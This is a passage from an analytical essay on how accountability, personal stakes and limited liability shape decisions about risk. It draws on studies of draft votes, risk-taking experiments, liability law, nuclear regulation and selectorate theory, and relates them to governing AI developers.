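Porter and Gibbons conclude that societies should be free to experiment, for example by giving informed voters more influence or choosing legislators by lottery. They do not claim that any of these systems would be safer than democracy. They call existential risk a significant but not decisive reason to reject a requirement of democracy, because they leave aside other arguments for equal votes, such as that people need them for self-respect.

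One objection is that a crowd can judge well even if its members know little. If 1,001 people vote independently on a question with two answers, and each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 74% of the time. Porter and Gibbons reply that voters are not independent and may be wrong more often than right about existential risk. If each had a 49% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 26% of the time. They add that most ballots do not offer voters a choice about existential risk.

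Another objection is that today's democracies are richer than today's autocracies and suffer fewer famines. Porter and Gibbons accept this, but think liberal institutions might explain more of the difference than elections do. They also point out that democracy's advantage over existing dictatorships does not show that it would outperform a liberal system nobody has tried.

That reply also limits what we can conclude about AI from the argument. Someone can doubt that democracy always minimises existential risk and still think it does better than any available alternative. In practice, the choice is usually whether existing decision-makers should answer to more people or fewer, rather than whether to replace elections with a well-designed council of experts. Porter and Gibbons require any political inequality to benefit the people who lose influence. But according to selectorate theory, rulers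 who no longer needed those people's votes would have less reason to benefit them.

### What deliberation can correct

Voters may neglect prevention because they have little reason to learn about it, rather than because they do not value it. In a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to resemble the population hears from experts, discusses the subject at length and makes recommendations. Each member of a 100-person assembly has far more influence than one voter among millions, so learning about the subject is worth the effort. Members also have no election to win, which removes the main incentive to pander.

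Ireland used a citizens' assembly to consider its near-total ban on abortion. The members recommended a much more liberal law, and a clear majority of voters then approved a change in a referendum. This shows that a small group can work through a divisive subject and reach a result the wider public accepts. But the members did not have to decide whether to make sacrifices now to prevent a future disaster.

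Climate change is a closer test. *Citizens Call for Sufficiency and Regulation* (Lage et al., 2023) compares the recommendations of European citizens' assemblies with their governments' climate plans. The assemblies generally wanted much stricter policies, especially more regulation. This suggests that ordinary people will accept sacrifices now for future benefits once they have studied a problem. But people who agree to spend weekends discussing climate change may have cared more about it beforehand, so deliberation may not have changed their minds. The comparison also doesn't show that the stricter policies would work better.

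Porter and Gibbons think chambers of randomly chosen people are among the most promising democratic reforms, because the members would hear from experts and discuss what they heard. But they note that the proposed bodies would mostly give advice, and suggest that a chamber that excluded especially ill-informed people might do better. Most voters would not have taken part in the discussions, and a president who followed an assembly's advice on preparedness would still face voters who have not rewarded preparedness in the past.

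Another difficulty for an assembly on AI is that experts disagree widely about the danger, so its conclusions could depend on which experts the organisers invited. A developer with more money and information than its critics could also influence what the members heard. Deliberation can correct neglect that comes from inattention, but it cannot produce a reliable probability when the experts do not have one.

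### Judging the decision instead of the result

Many of the problems described so far come from judging leaders by results. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on how people think when they expect to justify themselves, and found that accountability can reduce bias, make no difference or make bias worse. The effect depends partly on whether people have to answer for a decision's outcome (outcome accountability) or for how they made it (process accountability). Under process accountability, they have to show that they considered the evidence and had good reasons for their choice, even if it turned out badly.

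Process accountability would help the official in the drug-approval example. If she had to explain her reasoning, she could defend approving the product, even after an accident, by showing that it was worth 5 to the public on average. The president with a 10% chance of re-election would have to defend a project with an average loss of 55, even if it happened to succeed. Process accountability also suits the prevention of rare disasters, because an inspector can check whether a developer ran its tests and how it responded to failed tests, even in a year without a disaster.

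The effect of accountability also depends on the audience. In Lerner and Tetlock's review, people think most carefully when they know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to someone who is well informed, cares about accuracy and has not revealed a preferred answer. If they already know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it. A public hearing before legislators who have made up their minds may therefore do less good than an independent review.

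Process accountability also has limits. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three experiments in which people made judgments from several pieces of information. When each piece mattered separately, people who had to justify their process did better than people who had to answer for their results. This advantage disappeared in more complex tasks, where the meaning of one piece depended on the others. Judging whether an AI system is safe may be closer to the complex tasks, since a weakness that is harmless in a chatbot may be dangerous in a system that can act on its own.

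Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, warn that the experimental research favouring process accountability overlooks some problems. In a real organisation, people may follow an approved procedure because it protects them from criticism, even when they can see that it isn't working. This problem could arise with the external auditors that American developers have agreed to hire, if the auditors only check that a company followed its own rules. Auditors would need enough expertise and access to judge whether the rules were good, and enough independence to say when they were not.

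## How people and politicians decide when others pay

If decision-makers underweight harm to other people, they should become more careful when it could also affect their own families. This is hard to test, because people who face a danger usually differ in other ways from those who don't. A senator who opposes a war may have a son in the army, but he may also represent voters who oppose it. Conscription in the United States came close to an experiment, because it endangered some politicians' children and not others for reasons unrelated to politics.

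### Congress and the draft

McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2023), in *No Kin in the Game*, studied how members of Congress voted on conscription between 1917 and 1974, a period that includes both world wars and the wars in Korea and Vietnam. Because the draft applied only to men of certain ages, a legislator with a 22-year-old son had a personal stake in the vote that one with a 22-year-old daughter did not. If a draft bill passed, the son might die in combat, or the family might have to use its influence to keep him out of it.

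Chance determines a child's sex, so the two groups should otherwise have had similar voters, parties and opinions about war. McGuirk and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups in party, age, income or time in Congress. They also controlled for each legislator's number of sons and total number of children, so a general effect of raising boys could not explain the results.

McGuirk and colleagues found 248 votes related to the draft and used newspaper reports to work out which side of each vote favoured it. Some votes were misleading. In 1917, for example, isolationists supported letting the president conscript 500,000 men if too few volunteered within 90 days, because the original bill would have started drafting without asking for volunteers. They could classify 140 votes, involving 2,287 legislators with 5,737 children. Their main estimate excludes 37 votes on changing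 the draft ages and all legislators without a child of about draft age, leaving 103 votes and 1,427 legislators.

Having a draft-age son reduced legislators' support for conscription by 7 to 11 percentage points, from an average of 58%. Belonging to the president's party raised support by about 11 points, a similar-sized effect. On votes unrelated to the draft, legislators with draft-age sons were no less likely than others to side with well-known supporters of war.

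The comparison may understate the effect, because a legislator with a daughter might have had a son-in-law who could be drafted. McGuirk and colleagues therefore also compared legislators whose only son was just below or just above the upper age limit. Those with a son just above it were 18.8 percentage points more likely to support conscription. There was no similar difference around that age among legislators with an only daughter.

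### What happened when a son became too old

Having a draft-age son could also change a legislator's vote for unselfish reasons. A worried parent might learn more about what war does to soldiers and then oppose conscription for everyone's sake. In that case, we would expect the parent to keep opposing it after the son becomes too old to serve.

On average, legislators' support for conscription was about 12.5 points higher a year after their youngest son passed the age limit than a year before, compared with legislators whose youngest daughter passed it. That estimate is imprecise, but the estimate for three years afterwards is almost the same and statistically stronger. McGuirk and colleagues conclude that self-interest, rather than new information, changed the votes.

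Legislators' calculations about their own sons' safety are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A man registered for the draft had an estimated 0.2% chance of dying in battle, and one legislator's vote rarely decided whether a bill passed. Perhaps legislators thought about all the families in danger only while their own was one of them. Even if so, they gave the danger to other families less weight once their own sons were safe.

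### Which vote was better for the country

The results show that legislators vote differently when their own sons are in danger, so those without a son in danger had not been giving full weight to the burden on families who had one. The results don't show which vote was best for the country, because a legislator whose son was in danger could give that danger too much weight.

Suppose a country has 100 families, and 20 of them have a draft-age son. Conscription would make the country safer, which is worth 3 to each family, or 300 in total. It would also impose some average burden on those 20 families.

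| Who is counting | Draft costs each of the 20 families 10 | Draft costs each of the 20 families 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislator without a draft-age son | Gains 3, votes for | Gains 3, votes for |
| Legislator with a draft-age son | Loses 7, votes against | Loses 17, votes against |
| The country | Gains 100 | Loses 100 |

Each legislator votes the same way whether conscription is good or bad for the country. A legislator whose family had the same one-in-five exposure as the average family would gain 1 if conscription were good for the country and lose 1 if it were bad, so self-interest would lead to the right vote in both cases. A personal stake improves a decision when its costs and benefits are in the same proportion as the public's.

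McGuirk and colleagues estimate that if every legislator had been exposed to the draft, 30 of the 88 votes in which a majority supported conscription would have gone the other way. These include Senate votes that would have effectively ended the draft in 1970 and withdrawn American forces from southeast Asia in 1971, two years before the Paris Peace Accords. Many people would now consider those changes improvements, but fewer would say the same about a weaker draft during the Second World War.

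A private stake can also lead politicians to act against voters' wishes. Conscription was popular during the First World War, and senators were more likely to support it when they were about to face re-election. Legislators with draft-age sons were less likely to be re-elected then. During the Korean and Vietnam wars, when conscription was unpopular, they seem to have been re-elected slightly more often than others, although the difference could be due to chance. Voters may have punished some legislators for protecting their sons, but this risk did not stop those legislators from doing so.

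### Gambling with a stranger's money

In experiments, researchers can choose who bears a loss instead of waiting for a law to assign the loss. Typically, a person chooses between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble, either for herself or for a stranger. If people simply cared less about other people's losses, they would gamble more with the stranger's money.

On average, people take about as much risk when deciding for others as when deciding for themselves. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall tendency to take more or less risk for others. Some of the studies Polman and Wu reviewed in *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020) found a strong shift towards risk, while others found no shift or a shift towards caution. On average,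 the difference was very small at most, but it varied considerably between situations.

An average near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions. The effect of deciding for others depends partly on whether anyone can lose money. *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2016) reports a large experiment with real money and participants drawn at random from the Danish population. Its online appendix lists four groups, which decided for themselves, hypothetically, for another person, or for both themselves and another person. People took more risk for others than for themselves when losses were possible, but made the same choices for both when losses were impossible.

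The explanation that Andersson and colleagues favour is loss aversion, the tendency to care more about losing an amount of money than about gaining the same amount. Suppose a coin toss wins $10 or loses $6. It is worth $2 on average, but someone who counts losses double would value it at

0.5 · 10 − 0.5 · 2 · 6 = −1

and refuse it. If she counted a stranger's losses only one and a half times, the result would be 0.5 and she would accept on the stranger's behalf.

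Whether this is underweighting depends on what the stranger would want. If he also counts losses double, she gives his loss less weight than he would, even though he will probably end up richer. If he would, on reflection, consider his own loss aversion a mistake, she may have chosen better for him than he would have. Andersson and colleagues lean towards treating loss aversion as a bias. On that view, the extra risk looks more like better judgement than neglect.

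### When the decider shares the result

People may behave differently when they share the gains and losses of the person they are deciding for, as leaders would in a disaster that harmed everyone. Pahlke, Strasser and Vieider (2015), in *Responsibility effects in decision making under risk*, tested this with 144 people at a laboratory in Munich. A third decided only for themselves. The rest formed pairs in which one person chose and both received the same amount.

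Each decider made 40 choices. A typical choice was between a certain €6 and a coin toss for €12 or nothing. The certain amounts ranged from about €1 to €15. Some choices involved only losses, such as a certain loss of €6 or a coin toss between losing €12 and losing nothing. At the end, the experimenters picked three choices at random and paid them out.

When only gains were possible, people who were also responsible for a partner chose the safer option about 8 percentage points more often than people deciding only for themselves. When only losses were possible, those responsible for a partner took slightly more risk, although the difference could be due to chance.

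Their partners saw each choice and reported whether they were satisfied with it. For gains, the partners were satisfied with 87% of the safe choices and 59% of the risky ones. For losses, the gap was much smaller, at 72% and 60%. The deciders never saw these ratings, but their caution roughly matched their partners' preferences.

A second experiment, with 180 people, varied the chance of winning €10. When the chance was 90%, responsible deciders chose the certain amount more often than people deciding for themselves, although the evidence for this was weaker than in the first experiment. When the chance was 10%, they were no more cautious, and if anything gambled slightly more. Pahlke and colleagues conclude that responsibility does not make people more cautious in general. It may instead strengthen their existing habits, since people deciding for themselves also tend to avoid risk when a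 gain is likely and seek it when a gain is unlikely.

Fear of blame could explain part of this. *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* proposes that people choose sure gains for others because they can take credit for them, and avoid sure losses because they would have to take responsibility for them. If a company head believes that delaying a model is sure to lose her investors money, fear of blame might push her towards a risky release, even if the same fear would make her careful when the company was comfortably ahead.

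### When the decider has to explain

*Risk-taking for others under accountability* (Pahlke, Strasser and Vieider, 2012) found that having to justify a choice reduced loss aversion, although one might expect it to make people more cautious. The participants again made risky decisions for themselves and a passive partner, and some had to justify their choices. The 2015 paper adds that this requirement left other aspects of their attitude to risk unchanged.

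A person with less loss aversion is more willing to accept a gamble that could lose money. She might accept the earlier coin toss, for instance, because an average gain of $2 is easier to defend than a strong dislike of losing $6. This fits the earlier evidence that accountability for process can make people think more carefully, because careful thinking sometimes favours taking a risk.

Having to justify a release would therefore not necessarily make an AI developer delay it. If its managers could defend the decision by counting only the company's costs and benefits, explaining it would not make them include harm to outsiders unless the person hearing the explanation asked about it.

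### No stake and a stake only in the gains

In the simplest experiments, the decider earns the same whatever happens to the stranger, so she has no financial reason to be either careful or reckless. Many decisions about AI are different, because the people making them expect to benefit if things go well.

Suppose a manager can gamble her clients' money, with an equal chance of gaining $100 or losing $120. The clients would lose $10 on average, so she should refuse. Whether she refuses depends on how they pay her.

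| How the manager is paid | Her result if the gamble wins | Her result if it fails | Her average result | How much she must care about clients to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | $0 | $0 | $0 | Any amount |
| A tenth of gains and losses | $10 | −$12 | −$1 | Not at all |
| A tenth of gains only | $10 | $0 | $5 | More than 33 cents per client dollar |

If she earns a fixed wage, even the slightest concern for her clients is enough to make her refuse. If she is instead paid a share of the gains but bears none of the losses, refusing costs her $5 on average and saves her clients an average of $15, counting the bonus they would have paid her. She will then refuse only if she values a dollar of their money more than a third as much as a dollar of her own.

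A rarer and larger loss makes this worse. Suppose the gamble instead has a 99% chance of gaining $100 and a 1% chance of losing $10,900. The average loss before her bonus is still $10, but she now collects the bonus 99% of the time, so she expects $9.90 instead of $5. She would refuse only if she valued a dollar of the clients' money at least as much as about 50 cents of her own.

In *Risking Other People's Money* (2020), Andersson and his co-authors tested how people respond to incentives, such as bonuses, that reward them for taking risks on behalf of others. The sample was large and varied, not limited to students or bankers. People responded to the incentives "without much apparent concern for stakeholders", although some responded much less than others, and those with stronger social concerns were less willing to expose others to risk. The researchers conclude that such neglect does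 not require "financial psychopaths".

In experiments, ordinary people who gain nothing from putting a stranger at risk are not consistently reckless, but many will take the risk if someone pays them to. This is the experimental result most relevant to AI companies. It also helps explain why McGuirk and colleagues found a large effect in Congress. A legislator without a draft-age son had no child to lose but still shared in any safety or prestige a war brought, so he was more like someone paid a bonus for taking a risk than someone paid a fixed wage.

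People at AI companies have different financial stakes. An employee with share options, which give her the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, gains if the share price rises above that price and can let the options expire if it doesn't. A founder with billions of dollars in shares can lose most of that money if a disaster ruins the company. But if her model helps with a cyberattack that nobody traces back to it, she keeps her gains from the model and bears none of the financial loss from the attack, however much she has invested.

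An official who gets more blame than credit, as in the drug-approval example, has the opposite incentive. The best remedy is therefore to give decision-makers a share of the losses that roughly matches their share of the gains. Making bankers personally liable is based on the same idea. Taking away an AI executive's stock would remove her reason to gamble, but also her financial reason to protect the company.

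### From a few euros to a catastrophe

These experiments involve much less money than decisions about AI. Participants in the first Munich experiment earned an average of €22.49, and only two of the 144 lost money (€3.50 and €2). Anyone who owed money could work it off in the laboratory for €5 per half hour. Pahlke and colleagues limited how many choices involved losses for ethical reasons, and no researcher could have participants risk a stranger's life.

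They also did not test a small chance of a very large loss, the combination that best describes an AI catastrophe. Their loss gambles were all coin tosses, and they varied the probability only for gains. Many people already pay more than the average loss to insure against unlikely losses. If responsibility strengthens existing habits, it should make people more cautious about such losses, which would be encouraging but is still only a prediction.

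People may also treat a stranger's life differently from a stranger's money. In *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*, Stone, Choi and colleagues (2013) note that earlier studies found people taking more risk for others than for themselves where risk-taking is admired. They expected the opposite for physical safety, where people value caution, and found that people did choose less risk for others. The two reviews of experiments found the same for medical risks. This counts against the idea that people always care less about dangers to others, but a company head deciding on a release stands to gain money and status, and the people in danger are millions of strangers rather than one patient or friend.

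The votes in Congress involved real deaths and power, so they are better evidence about leaders than a gamble for €12. But legislators knew what war was like and could picture the particular person they might lose, whereas nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, and most leaders would have no reason to think their own child was in more danger than anyone else's.

Experience would not correct a mistake about a rare disaster quickly either. If 120 people each took a gamble with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, there would be an 89% chance that nobody suffered one. They might all conclude that the gamble was safe, but taking it 1,000 times would carry a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

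## How firms behave when their losses are capped

The law sometimes changes how much a company can lose. If Shavell's judgment-proof argument is right, a company will take less care when its possible losses shrink and more care when they grow. Comparing rich companies with poor ones would be a weak test of this, because a poor company may also have older equipment or worse managers. The best studies use a new law or court ruling that changed who would pay for harm at some companies but not at others.

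### Texas oil and gas producers

An oil well can pollute groundwater, and somebody has to plug it when it runs dry. Suppose a small company could drill a well that would earn $50,000 and then cost $80,000 to clean up. If the owners take out the earnings and leave only $10,000 in the company, they can let it go bankrupt and come out $40,000 ahead. The state has to pay the other $70,000, and society loses $30,000 overall.

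In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring producers to buy bonds or insurance to cover damage they could not pay for themselves. According to the American Economic Association, insurers set each producer's premium based on its safety history and its ability to pay for environmental damage. The law therefore cost risky small companies the most and changed little for large companies, which could already pay.

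Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) used the state's records to study how producers responded. Small companies produced less, and their environmental outcomes improved substantially. Larger companies with better environmental records took over most of the lost production. The rest was expensive to produce and, like the well in the example, may have cost society more than it was worth. In a 2014 working paper, Boomhower estimated that about 6% of producers left the market immediately. Most were small, and they tended to have poor environmental records. Among the smallest 80% of companies that stayed, oil production fell by about 4%.

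The main doubt is why the small companies left. Some may have left because they could not afford the premium, even though they were safe. The improvement also came partly from careless companies leaving and partly from the remaining ones having more reason to be careful. Both reduce harm, but only the second shows companies changing their behaviour because they had more to lose.

A law like this also does little if the cover is too small. Public Citizen's *Fueling Failure*, a campaign group's report on the largest oil and gas bankruptcies of 2018 to 2020, found that the companies had bought $281 million in bonds. That was less than a fifth of the $1.6 billion they expected to owe for environmental damage, and less than 3% of the $10.3 billion that cleaning up their wells might cost.

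### Toxic waste after a Supreme Court ruling

A 1998 American court ruling had the opposite effect to the Texas law, reducing what some companies could lose. Under a 1980 law known as Superfund, the federal government can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, even after the sites have closed. A clean-up costs $43 million on average, and the largest claims have been for billions. The government claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, but the company filed for bankruptcy and the government recovered only a fraction.

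Many polluting plants belong to a subsidiary, a company that another company (the parent) owns. Federal courts used to disagree about when the parent had to pay for a bankrupt subsidiary's pollution. In some regions, the parent had to pay if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. In others, it had to pay only if it had abused the legal separation between the two companies, for instance to commit fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and ruled that a parent had to pay only if it had abused the separation or had run the polluting plant itself.

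The ruling gave parent companies more protection in the first group of regions and changed little in the second. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared plants in the two groups between 1994 and 2003, using data on 6,953 parent companies. Its main estimates compare plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased the toxic waste they put into the ground by 5% to 9% relative to the others.

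Several details suggest that the ruling caused the increase. Plants without a parent company gained no protection from the ruling, and Akey and Appel found no increase at them. They also found no clear change in air or water pollution, which Superfund clean-ups seldom deal with. The increase was about as large for chemicals known to harm people as for other chemicals, so companies were not just being careless with the safer ones.

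The companies seem to have spent less on prevention rather than produced more. Each year, plants reported whether they had changed their production process, for example by modifying equipment, to reduce the waste from each chemical. They had made such changes in about 5% of cases on average, and the ruling lowered that figure by 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points. The use of cheaper measures, such as better record-keeping, did not change, and neither did output or the number of workers.

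If the judgment-proof argument is right, companies whose subsidiaries cannot pay should respond most, because a parent's protection matters only in that case. The increase in waste came from subsidiaries with below-average credit scores. It was also larger where the parent was close to financial trouble, and where top executives' pay rewarded them for large swings in the share price. Akey and Appel warn that these groups differ in other ways too. Investors apparently understood the ruling's value, since shares in the parents with the most to gain rose about 1% more than shares in other parents around the time of the court hearing.

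### Doubts about the pollution estimate

The 5% to 9% figure depends on a disputed statistical method. Most plants put none of a given chemical into the ground, and a few put in very large amounts. Akey and Appel therefore added 1 to each amount in pounds and took the logarithm, which turns equal percentage changes into equal steps and stops the largest plants from dominating the result. *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance* (Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw, 2022) shows that this common method can get even the direction of an effect wrong.

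An example with two plants shows how the method can mislead.

| Plant | Pounds before | Pounds after | Change in log(1 + pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small plant | 0 | 10 | +2.40 |
| Large plant | 10,000 | 9,000 | −0.11 |
| Both | 10,000 | 9,010 | +1.15 on average |

The average logarithm rises steeply although the two plants together pollute almost 10% less.

Cohn and colleagues reanalysed Akey and Appel's data with Poisson regression, which estimates the percentage change in average pollution and can handle zeros without adding a constant to the data. The estimated effect changed from an increase of about 5% to a decrease of about 5%. But the new estimate is compatible with anything from a 27% fall to a 25% rise, so it neither confirms nor rules out the original result.

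The finding about prevention is more secure because this criticism does not apply to it. Plants either changed their production process or did not, so Akey and Appel did not need to take logarithms. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that subsidiaries cut precautions when their parent companies had less to lose, and weaker evidence that they polluted more as a result.

Even if the original estimate is right, an increase of 5% to 9% is modest. The ruling left the subsidiaries with other reasons to be careful, since they could still lose everything they owned and other environmental laws still applied to them.

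### Bankers who married after a new law

In both of these cases, a company paid for decisions that people made. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies what happens when managers' own families have less to lose. In nineteenth-century New England, a banker's creditors could traditionally take property that his wife had brought to the marriage. States then passed laws protecting that property, but only for couples who married afterward. Two men running similar banks could therefore face different losses depending on when they had married.

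Suppose a banker has $10,000 of his own and his wife has $15,000. He is considering a loan that is equally likely to earn him $12,000 or leave him $20,000 in debt. If creditors can take the property of both, the couple would lose $4,000 on average, so he refuses. If they can take only his $10,000, the couple would gain $1,000 on average, so he makes the loan. If the loan goes bad, the bank's creditors bear the other $10,000 of the loss.

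Koudijs and colleagues studied New England banks from 1867 to 1880. Marital property laws had limited the liability of bankers who married after the laws passed. Banks run by these managers borrowed more relative to their capital than other banks, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878.

The bankers who married later were probably younger and less experienced, which could explain some of the bad loans. Inexperience is a less convincing explanation for why the effects were strongest among the bankers whose liability had fallen the most. Of the three studies, this one comes closest to testing whether individual decision-makers underweight risks, because the person who chose the loans was also the person whose losses the law had capped.

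### Bank shareholders and depositors

From the 1860s to the 1930s, shareholders in many American banks could lose more than their investment. Under a rule called double liability, someone who held shares with a face value of $1,000 in a failed bank could lose the shares and owe the bank's creditors up to another $1,000.

Most of the research suggests that stricter shareholder liability made banks safer. Esty (1998), in *The Impact of Contingent Liability on Commercial Bank Risk Taking*, found that banks with stricter liability held fewer risky assets and were less likely to buy more of them when their finances got worse. Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2019), in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, compared about 4,200 banks in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. Banks with ordinary limited liability got into serious trouble almost 30% more often than banks whose shareholders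 could owe more.

Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, found that banks with double liability took less risk in normal times but were no safer during widespread financial distress. One possible reason is that shareholders who have lost their savings elsewhere cannot pay what they owe. The same problem would arise after an AI disaster that damaged the whole economy, because the developer's owners would also lose money on their other investments.

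Deposit insurance protects a bank's customers rather than its owners. Customers who cannot lose their money have no reason to leave a reckless bank, so the bank can take more risk without paying more to borrow. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002), in *Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability?*, studied 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that banking crises were more likely in those with formal deposit insurance, especially where regulation and the rule of law were weak. Countries that expect a crisis may be more likely to introduce insurance, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

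Other studies did not find that deposit insurance increased risk-taking. *Deposit Insurance and Risk-Taking Behavior in the Credit Union Industry* (Karels and McClatchey, 1999) found no evidence that American credit unions took more risk after they adopted it. Credit unions belong to their customers and have no outside shareholders who profit from a successful gamble. In Europe, *Deposit Insurance, Moral Hazard and Market Monitoring* (Gropp and Vesala, 2004) found that formal insurance may have reduced risk-taking. Before it existed, large creditors had often expected the government to rescue everyone. Formal limits on coverage gave uncovered creditors a reason to monitor the bank.

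These results suggest that protecting people from losses does the most damage when someone can profit from the extra risk and nobody else is watching.

### Nuclear power, where the law caps liability

American nuclear power is the best counterexample to the judgment-proof argument. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the industry must pay after an accident. Each operator buys about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million for each reactor it owns, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress would have to decide what to do about any further damage. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has cost more than ¥20 trillion, about ten times the American limit.

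The operator that caused the accident would pay no more per reactor into this shared fund than its most careful competitor. Based on the judgment-proof argument alone, we would therefore expect American operators to neglect the worst accidents. Yet the only major accident at an American commercial reactor, the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, released little radiation.

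Regulation is one reason nuclear operators take care even though their losses are capped. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every reactor, keeps its own inspectors at the plants, and can shut a plant down. A shutdown is expensive, because a reactor costs almost as much to maintain idle as when it is selling electricity. Operators therefore have a financial reason to avoid even small faults. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) studied American reactors that regulated utilities sold to companies that competed for profit. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved.

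Operators also inspect one another. After Three Mile Island, they realised that one company's accident could turn the public against all of them, and within months they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, regularly visit and grade each plant, and chief executives see how their plants compare with everyone else's. The shared fund also gives operators a financial interest in each other's safety, since a company with ten reactors could owe about $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

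*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how this worked at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. The institute had criticised the plant for years, but its owner changed little. In 1987, the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner's board a damning assessment of the company's management, and the top executives soon left. Rees concludes that peer pressure works partly because everyone knows the government can step in if it fails.

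Both kinds of inspection can fail. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had been growing for years, and both the commission and the institute had missed it.

### Can regulation and peer inspection replace liability?

The nuclear record shows that a dangerous industry can be fairly safe even though the law limits what it pays for accidents. The limit may still have made the industry less safe than it would otherwise have been, but there is no similar American industry with unlimited liability to compare it with. A few decades without a catastrophe are also weak evidence about a type of accident that might happen once in several centuries.

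Japanese law made nuclear operators liable for all the damage they caused, with no upper limit. Tokyo Electric Power, the owner of the Fukushima plant, calculated in 2008 that a tsunami more than 15 metres high could reach the site, but it had not built adequate defences by the time one did. The damage was far more than the company could pay, and the government had to support it so that victims would receive compensation. Even without a legal cap, the company's losses were limited by its ability to pay. In this case, better regulation would probably have done more good than a stricter liability law.

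The American toxic-waste case is less encouraging about regulation. When the Supreme Court reduced parent companies' liability, companies cut their precautions even though another federal law still set rules for handling and disposing of toxic waste at working plants. Akey and Appel describe such rules as an imperfect substitute for liability, because regulators have limited information about each plant and deal mostly with operating sites, while Superfund also covers abandoned ones. Regulation seems to replace liability best when inspectors can see the danger before any harm occurs and can stop the activity immediately.

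Peer inspection may be harder for AI developers than it was for American nuclear operators. The nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate regions when they founded their institute, so they could share their mistakes without losing customers to each other. They also used similar reactors and answered to the same regulator. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and a detailed inspection could reveal a company's most valuable secrets to its rivals.

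AI developers share a reputation, which gives them one of the same reasons to cooperate that nuclear operators have. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* treats the damage that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would do to the whole industry as a collective action problem. Nuclear operators overcame their version of this problem only after an accident showed them how much they could lose.

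### How far these cases resemble AI developers

Like the companies in these studies, frontier developers could cause more harm than they could pay for, and the law protects their shareholders from owing the rest. A developer could also put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, as companies in other industries do. The Bestfoods ruling shows that such an arrangement can depend heavily on the details of the law.

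The Texas law mainly changed the behaviour of small producers, and the American plants that polluted more belonged to financially weak subsidiaries. These studies are therefore better evidence about small AI developers than about one worth more than $1 trillion.

But market value can disappear quickly. A developer that relies on new investment to pay for its computing power could be in financial trouble soon after investors lose confidence. Akey and Appel's results suggest that a company is most likely to cut spending on precautions when it is in financial trouble, and the people affected would have little warning.

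AI also lacks the accident record that made the Texas law work. Insurers there could look up a producer's safety history and charge careless companies more. No AI developer has yet caused a catastrophe, and a model's past behaviour may reveal little about a more capable successor, so insurers would struggle to reward careful developers with lower premiums.

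## Whether governments that answer to more people protect them better

*The Logic of Political Survival* tested selectorate theory on data from countries around the world and seemed to show that leaders who depend on more people provide better schools, longer lives and more freedom. Five years after the book came out, two other political scientists found a statistical error that had inflated most of those results. The dispute that followed is about how to measure a coalition and how to separate its effects from those of democracy in general. Studies of places where people suddenly gained a say in government decisions, or where a border denied them one, avoid much of that difficulty.

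### The error in the original tests

Countries whose leaders need a large coalition of supporters are mostly democracies, which also tend to have a free press and independent courts. If their citizens live longer, the cause could be the press or the courts rather than the size of the coalition. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to compare countries that are equally democratic but have coalitions of different sizes.

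Suppose literacy depends only on whether the press is free. In countries with a free press, 80% of people can read, and in other countries 60% can. Coalition size has no effect on literacy, but a free press is more common where coalitions are large.

| Coalition | Literacy with a free press | Literacy without one | Share of countries with a free press | Average literacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% | 60% | 1 in 5 | 64% |
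| Large | 80% | 60% | 4 in 5 | 76% |

Large coalitions appear to raise literacy by 12 points when we compare averages across all countries. Their true effect is zero, which we find by comparing only countries with the same kind of press.

Clarke and Stone (2008) showed in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* that the book used residualization, a method that looks like the second comparison but gives the same answer as the first. It first predicts how democratic each country should be from the size of its coalition, then controls only for the difference between the country's actual score and that prediction. This difference contains none of the overlap between democracy and coalition size, so anything that both could explain counts as an effect of the coalition. In the example, the method would give the full 12 points.

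Clarke and Stone repeated the book's main tests with the actual democracy scores in place of the leftovers.

| Outcome | Published effect of moving from the smallest to the largest coalition | Corrected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Government spending as a share of national income | Rises by 2.3 points | Falls by 4.5 points |
| Savings rate | Rises by 12.6 points | Falls by 2.6 points, possibly by chance |
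| Life expectancy | Rises by nearly 13.5 years | Rises by less than 3.4 years |
| Illiteracy | Falls by 20% to 40% | Falls by about a third as much |

Of the 70 results checked, 33 no longer supported the theory. In 28, chance could now explain the effect, and in the other five it was significant but in the opposite direction. The method had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70. A few estimates, including those for trade and the number of doctors, became stronger.

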